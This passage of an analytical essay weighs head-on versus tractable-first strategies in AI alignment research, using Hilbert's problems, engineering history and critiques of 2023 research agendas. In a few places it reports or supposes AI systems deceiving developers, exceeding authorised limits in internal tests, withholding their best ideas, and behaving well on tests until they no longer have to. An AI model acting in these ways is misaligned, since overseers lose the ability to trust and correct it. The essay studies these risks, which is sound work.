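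Some of this work was valuable in its own right. The results on the first problem, for example, helped to create a branch of set theory. But the table counts only problems, and a fair count of special cases would have to include all of them, even those that nobody published.

### Why the counts do not carry over to other fields

Hilbert chose problems he thought were attractive and within reach, and his fame then helped draw able people to them. An ordinary hard problem has neither advantage. Mathematicians also agree on what a finished solution looks like, and they can now check a proof by computer before anyone understands it. In most other fields, people cannot check a solution as decisively and may not agree on what they were trying to solve.

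Hilbert's problems also had no deadline. Counting from the date of the lecture, the tenth took 70 years and the Riemann hypothesis took 126, and the delays caused no disaster. For someone with thirty years to solve a problem, the four solved within that time are more relevant than the 12 that were eventually solved.

The table is least useful for comparing strategies, because it has almost no head-on attacks to compare with the rest. Artin's proof is the only clear "no" in the last column, and it came out of a broader theory of number systems, so even that was not simply a head-on attack. In his lecture Hilbert advised mathematicians who were stuck to look for simpler problems that they had not yet fully solved, and he thought they almost always did this already, perhaps without realising it. Maynard's comment about the Riemann hypothesis suggests that mathematicians who can't find a simpler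 problem work on something else. If nearly everyone tries special cases, special cases will appear in the history of nearly every solved problem, whether or not they are the best way to solve it.

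## What a fair comparison would say about alignment research

Success rates for other sets of past efforts are very different from the rate for Hilbert's list. Someone who thinks alignment is like a hard mathematical problem might start from an 11% chance of success within ten years, because mathematicians solved 2 of the 18 problems in that time, counting the doubtful solutions. Someone who thinks it is like turning a laboratory result into a reliable treatment might start from 1% to 5%, the share of promising medical findings that succeeded within about 20 years. Others compare it to a large engineering project, and nobody has counted how often those succeed.

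### Steam engines and Apollo

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares alignment with past engineering projects by the person-years each takes. Its author thinks making AI safe is harder than developing the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo programme. The author guesses that researchers have done 10% to 20% of the work, but doubts they will finish before superintelligence arrives.

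That guess implies different timelines depending on how fast the effort grows. If the first 10% to 20% took ten years and people keep working at the same rate, the rest will take 40 to 90 years. If the total work done doubles every two years, the rest will take five to seven years.

Both calculations assume that more work reliably brings the solution closer. That was roughly true of Apollo, but not of circuit lower bounds, where the methods of the 1980s could not have resolved P versus NP however many people had used them. If alignment is more like circuit lower bounds, "10% done" has no clear meaning.

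Most of the disagreement may be about which past problems alignment should be compared to. Suppose two people agree that engineering projects of this size succeed 60% of the time and that problems needing a new theory succeed 5% of the time. One is 80% sure that alignment is the engineering kind, and the other is 20% sure. Their estimates of the chance that alignment succeeds are then 49% and 16%, and more research into the history of either kind would do little to narrow that gap.

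### The exception argument

A commenter on Wentworth's post accepts much of the historical defence. He somewhat agrees that working under the streetlight is a good way to run a large scientific project in a field without a settled theory. He thinks the alignment field of 2024 would eventually solve the real problems that way, even if every computer disappeared, but that it would take far too long.

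He argues that alignment is an exception because it has a "cruel deadline" and requires people to understand aspects of minds that nobody has yet conceived of. For example, researchers do not know how a mind represents values, or what happens to those values when an AI reflects on itself and changes.

A simple model shows why a deadline could reverse the usual advice. Suppose the tractable-first strategy needs five successive steps, each taking ten years on average, while the head-on strategy needs a single insight that takes 200 years on average. In both cases, the chance of finishing the current step does not change from year to year.

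| Time available | Five tractable steps | One rare insight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.4% | 5% |
| 30 years | 18% | 14% |
| 100 years | 97% | 39% |

Given a century, the tractable-first strategy is much better, but given ten years it almost never works, because all five steps would have to go unusually fast. A historian who looked only at problems with no deadline would see only results like those in the bottom row, and would recommend the wrong strategy to someone facing the deadline in the top row.

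But the deadline does not make the head-on strategy good. Its chance of success is only 5% in the top row, and it would be 0.5% if the insight took 2,000 years on average. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for alignment. Soares guessed that MIRI's theorists would need a century at their previous pace.

Faster research would also change the comparison. If AI systems made each of the five steps five times as fast, the tractable-first strategy would have a 56% chance of success within ten years. The head-on strategy's chance would rise to 22% if insights also arrived five times as fast. Many people who want to automate alignment research hope for speedups like these.

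The commenter's second reason is harder to quantify. If one of the necessary steps depends on an idea that no tractable subproblem leads to, speeding up the other steps will not help. He may be right, but researchers have often been wrong about which ideas were missing. Many critics thought neural networks lacked something essential to language, and some of what seemed to be missing appeared when developers trained larger networks on more text.

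### Alignment as engineering

In his reply to Richard Ngo, Eric Drexler compares alignment to spaceflight to challenge the idea that alignment needs a special insight. He argues that scientists try to understand something that exists, whereas alignment researchers are trying to make something. He also cites computing, where engineers got from vacuum tubes to nanoscale electronics without such an insight.

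If he is right, working on tractable subproblems is simply how engineers work. But his examples depend on earlier science. Rocket engineers already had Newton's laws and the equation relating a rocket's speed to its fuel, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published in 1903. The move from vacuum tubes to modern chips included the transistor, which Isenson thought nobody would likely have invented without wave mechanics. It is unclear whether alignment researchers have an equivalent of Newton's laws or are still looking for one.

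Engineers could also fail many times and try again. In December 1957, the rocket carrying the first satellite the United States tried to launch exploded on the launch pad, and another rocket put a satellite into orbit less than two months later. Soares and others expect that a serious enough alignment failure would leave nobody able to try again. Drexler thinks alignment problems may arise with many AI services instead of the single all-purpose system people usually assume, which could leave more room for correction.

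The survivorship mistake is also easy to make with spaceflight. The Soviet Union tried to send people to the Moon too, with a giant rocket called the N1. All four of its launches failed between 1969 and 1972, and the government kept the programme largely secret until the late 1980s. Anyone who used Apollo as the model for a large engineering project before then would have left out its closest comparison.

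The engineering view would not necessarily make alignment easy either. Another commenter on Ngo's post, who has worked on safety-critical machines, argued that many dangers would remain even if he had a formally verified algorithm for an aligned AI. The proof checker might have a bug, the hardware might be faulty, or people might gradually stop following the safety procedures. Safety engineers ask how bad each such failure could be and whether anyone would notice it. A researcher who made one component more reliable would be doing useful work in this tradition, but could not claim to have made the whole system safe.

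### Comparing real work with a real alternative

In another reply, a commenter accuses Wentworth of the nirvana fallacy, rejecting a real option because it falls short of an imagined perfect one. The commenter is sympathetic to the charge that most practical alignment work is streetlighting, but thinks Wentworth goes too far in dismissing the whole field. As a comparison, the commenter points to capabilities research, which has made alarmingly fast progress even though, in his view, at least 90% of the papers at the main machine learning conference contribute nothing to general AI.

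Wentworth replied that he did not mind a field in which 90% of the work was poor, but objected that the worst alignment work spread best. The commenter answered that this had been true of AI capabilities too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and when the paper showing how predictably language models improve with size first came out, hardly anyone noticed it.

This is a good answer to the claim that a badly behaved field cannot make progress. But the commenter chose his example knowing that language models had succeeded, and other fields with the same bad incentives may have produced nothing. He seems aware of the problem, since he says that when GPT-2 appeared it was unclear whether it was a first step towards general AI or a curiosity. He thinks interpretability is in that position now.

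Wentworth largely agreed with the commenter about interpretability. He wrote that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems of alignment if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have, so on this agenda they disagreed mostly about the deadline. They disagreed much more about four other kinds of work, including scalable oversight and deliberately creating misaligned models to study. The commenter thought these were promising, while Wentworth thought they were basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people.

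The fallacy is to compare tractable-first work as people actually do it with successful head-on work. When real head-on work fails, it is typically because people persist with a doomed approach. A third commenter guessed that this had historically harmed alignment as much as streetlighting had. He thought that decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, had once taken up about 30% of alignment researchers' time, though he asked others to correct the figure. He also believed that MIRI had concentrated on decision theory partly because that was the easiest area to hire for. If so, streetlighting also partly shaped the field's best-known head-on programme.

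### Five agendas from 2023

Sampling alignment research itself avoids some of the problems with analogies. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, published in March 2023, reviews the main lines of technical research at the time. It classes tests for dangerous abilities in AI systems as governance, on the grounds that they buy time without directly solving the technical problem. The sample includes all five technical agendas the piece covers, whatever happened to them.

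| Agenda in 2023 | Mainly | What its proponents wanted | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic arguments | Theory | To explain a network's behaviour well enough to predict rare failures | Unfinished |
| MIRI's agent foundations | Theory | To understand how an ideal agent would reason and choose | MIRI's team left in 2024, though others continue |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Experiment | To work out what a network is computing from its internal workings | Partial results, core open |
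| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Experiment | To train models to behave as people prefer | Widely used, core open |
| Scalable oversight | Experiment | To let people supervise AI on work they cannot judge unaided | Partial results, core open |

RLHF made the most measurable progress. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. Researchers began with simple behaviours in toy environments and soon applied the method to language models. In *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, recalls that several of RLHF's developers justified it as a first step towards scalable oversight.

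The three proposals for scalable oversight circulating around 2018 were debate, Paul Christiano's iterated amplification (which combines many AI systems that imitate people) and Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling (in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems). Ngo thinks the hoped-for next step after RLHF essentially "never came". He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight, and neither got very far. Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AI models, and Ngo doubts that it can reliably tell whether current models are deceiving it. He says that debate is the only one of the three proposals with substantial theoretical results, but that he has not yet properly evaluated its main theory.

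Interpretability shows why the date of the list matters. Its best-known method since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another network's activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. In May 2024 Anthropic used it to find millions of features in one of its commercial models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. In March 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a simpler method was better at spotting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and they gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Sparse autoencoders were not yet prominent in March 2023, so they belong in the sample only as part of the interpretability agenda. Adding them as a sixth agenda because they later became famous or disappointed would mean choosing a case by its outcome.

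The two theoretical agendas are harder to grade. MIRI shifted its priorities to policy and public communication in 2024, and its agent foundations team left. Ngo is now enthusiastic about using agent foundations theory to align neural networks. But in a reply to Ngo's first retrospective, a mathematician who contributed the main idea behind one of the theory's well-known results called it an extremely fun field of mathematics with little connection to aligning the AI that companies are building now. Christiano's work on heuristic arguments continues, and Ngo is open to the idea that it contains something important.

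None of the five has solved the core of alignment, but this is very weak evidence about their prospects. Even if each had a 45% chance of succeeding by now, all five would have failed about one time in twenty. They have also had less than four years, and mathematicians solved only one of the 18 Hilbert problems that quickly. The five are also not independent, since Christiano played a leading part in three of them.

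The essay that supplied the list also introduces biases. Its author thought nobody had a good enough plan. The essay covers the prominent agendas, so a researcher who left after a few months, like Wentworth's Alice, would not appear in it. Some of the judgements of success come from Ngo, who has a strong view of what went wrong. A proper study would use a larger list and graders with no stake in the answer.

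### When a success shortens the deadline

Ngo's main complaint is that alignment researchers helped make AI more powerful. He recounts that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, justified scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly by arguing that alignment researchers needed models good enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values. OpenAI then used RLHF to turn such models into assistants. It also built WebGPT, a model that could look things up online. One of WebGPT's developers presented it as alignment work because it might make models more honest. A researcher on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as WebGPT without the web.

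Christiano has argued that RLHF mattered less than this suggests, because OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo is sceptical. OpenAI had found that its raters preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Another researcher pointed out that this comparison probably overstated the benefit of RLHF, because OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please the same raters.

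If Ngo is right, a study of research strategies should also record whether a programme shortened the time available to everyone else. In the model with five steps, cutting the deadline from 20 years to 15 reduces the chance of success from 5.3% to 1.9%. A programme that completed one of the steps could therefore still have done more harm than good by shortening the deadline. The historical cases offer little guidance on this, because proving special cases of Hilbert's problems did not make those problems more dangerous.

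People who replied to Ngo's first retrospective asked what would have happened otherwise. One suggested that alignment researchers had advanced capabilities more than alignment simply because capabilities were much easier to advance. If so, the researchers may not have made a mistake, since they may have had no better option. Ngo does not claim to be confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

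In a reply to the second retrospective, a member of a small research group called ACS pointed out a form of survivorship bias in judgements like these. He recalled that in early 2023 the group had discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to think, and had deliberately not published them. He said that people get almost no credit for steps they do not take. He gave the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for his integrity and who became well known partly because he had joined OpenAI before leaving on principle. Somebody who had refused to join would have been harder to notice.

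Ngo's own use of history has a similar weakness. When someone objected that intelligence is probably too messy for an elegant theory, he asked whether people would have said the same about physics before Newton, life before Darwin or mathematical thinking before Turing. He concluded that betting on messiness had been a terrible choice in many fields, though not all. But his examples are all fields where someone found an elegant theory. To learn how often that happens, he would also need to count the fields where people looked for one and failed. Another participant said that only a few people had ever seriously looked for such a theory of intelligence. That makes the lack of success so far less discouraging, but it does not show that one exists.

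### Two results from 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that automated AI researchers had mitigated ten target failures. The following month, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Reuters, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

Both are limited evidence about the tractable-first strategy, the first for it and the second against it. Anthropic's result matters because, if AI systems can do alignment research, the steps in the earlier model may take much less time. But a target failure is one that somebody has already identified and can measure. Even if the ten had been a random sample of such failures and the automated researchers had tried no others, the share they could fix might be as low as 74%. We would also learn nothing from the sample about failures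 that nobody had thought to look for.

A commenter on an essay about automating alignment research argued that a person can usually check a gap that an AI reviewer finds in an analysis, but has no good way to confirm that nothing is missing when the reviewer finds no gaps. He gave an example from brain science, where some sources report that cells take about one millisecond to reabsorb certain chemical signals and others report ten. He believes the lower figure measures how long the chemicals take to drift out of the gap between cells. Repeating the experiment would give the same number every time, so someone has to notice that it measures something else. Automated researchers could likewise raise a score reliably without improving what people thought it measured.

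The essay's author was more hopeful. He thought that if AI systems were not deliberately withholding their best ideas, getting good work from them should be about as hard in much of alignment research as in other sciences. He worried more about the parts that resemble philosophy, where experiments and proofs help little.

Ngo has a different objection. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?*, a post responding to his first retrospective, quotes his list of strategies that seem likely to repeat old mistakes. The list includes building automated alignment researchers, which he thinks is very close to automating capabilities research. He suggests that if people had pursued this strategy a few years earlier, they might well have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

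The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI's methods fell short of the company's own standards for that model. It also shows that the company's tests caught the problem and that it acted on the results. But the next version of the same methods might work, and the decision would then look like an ordinary engineering delay. The failure also doesn't favour working directly on the core problem, because no programme taking that approach had offered OpenAI a method that would have kept the model within its limits.

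Both results are consistent with *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which argues that models are becoming more aligned by several measures as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. Danger can grow even while a measure improves. For example, if a new model fails half as often as the last one but people give it ten times as many dangerous tasks, they should expect five times as many dangerous failures.

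Someone who believes that current work is reaching the core would expect reports of fixed failures, and so would Soares, who accepts that such progress is real. Suppose the first person puts the chance of a report like Anthropic's at 90% and Soares puts it at 80%. A reader who thought the two views equally likely should move only from 50% to 53% in favour of the first.

### Writing down the core in advance

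A result can count for much more if people agree beforehand on what it would mean. Some researchers have already put their views on record. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect disaster, including that nobody knows what goes on inside large neural networks, that training an AI on a goal does not generally make it adopt that goal, and that people cannot tell from a very capable AI's output whether the consequences will be good. Christiano replied with 27 disagreements. A historian in 2040 could quote either of them to show what a leading researcher had considered the core of the problem.

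But she would struggle to say whether anyone had solved it. The commenter who worried about persisting with doomed approaches notes that many such statements describe something missing, whereas researchers need a well-defined problem, such as how to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Interpretability researchers have learned something about what happens inside neural networks, so Yudkowsky's first statement is less true than it was, but its wording leaves unclear how much they would have to learn to make it false.

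A more useful statement would specify the kind of AI system it covers, the behaviour that counts as a failure, the highest acceptable failure rate, and what may change between developing a method and testing it. Wentworth's test is whether a piece of work will still be relevant once the rest of the problem has been solved and several other things have changed unpredictably. Researchers could turn this test into an experiment by settling on a method in advance and applying it unchanged to a much more capable model built by another team.

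For example, a critic and a defender of scalable oversight might agree on this statement in 2027: "The core problem is supervising an AI on work that its supervisors cannot check. We will count a method as progress on the core problem if, unchanged, it catches at least 99% of deliberate errors by a model two generations later, on tasks where only the testers know the right answers." They should publish the statement with its date and say how each would change their mind if the method passed or failed. Other researchers could publish rival statements, since theorists disagree about the core problem and a historian should not have to rely on one pair's definition.

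The acceptable failure rate matters because some failures are too dangerous to allow even once. If testers see no failures in 300 trials, they can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a failure. Christiano's heuristic arguments are partly an attempt to estimate such small probabilities by understanding a neural network instead of waiting for it to fail.

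Soares could object that even this test leaves out what he fears most, since a model that has passed the sharp left turn might recognise the test and behave well until it no longer had to. The defender could then ask what result from a weaker model would make him more confident that the method will work. If he can name one, they can test for it. If he thinks no such result could count, they will have to settle the matter by arguing about how AI systems generalise, because he would expect the same successful experiments whether or not the method was going to work.
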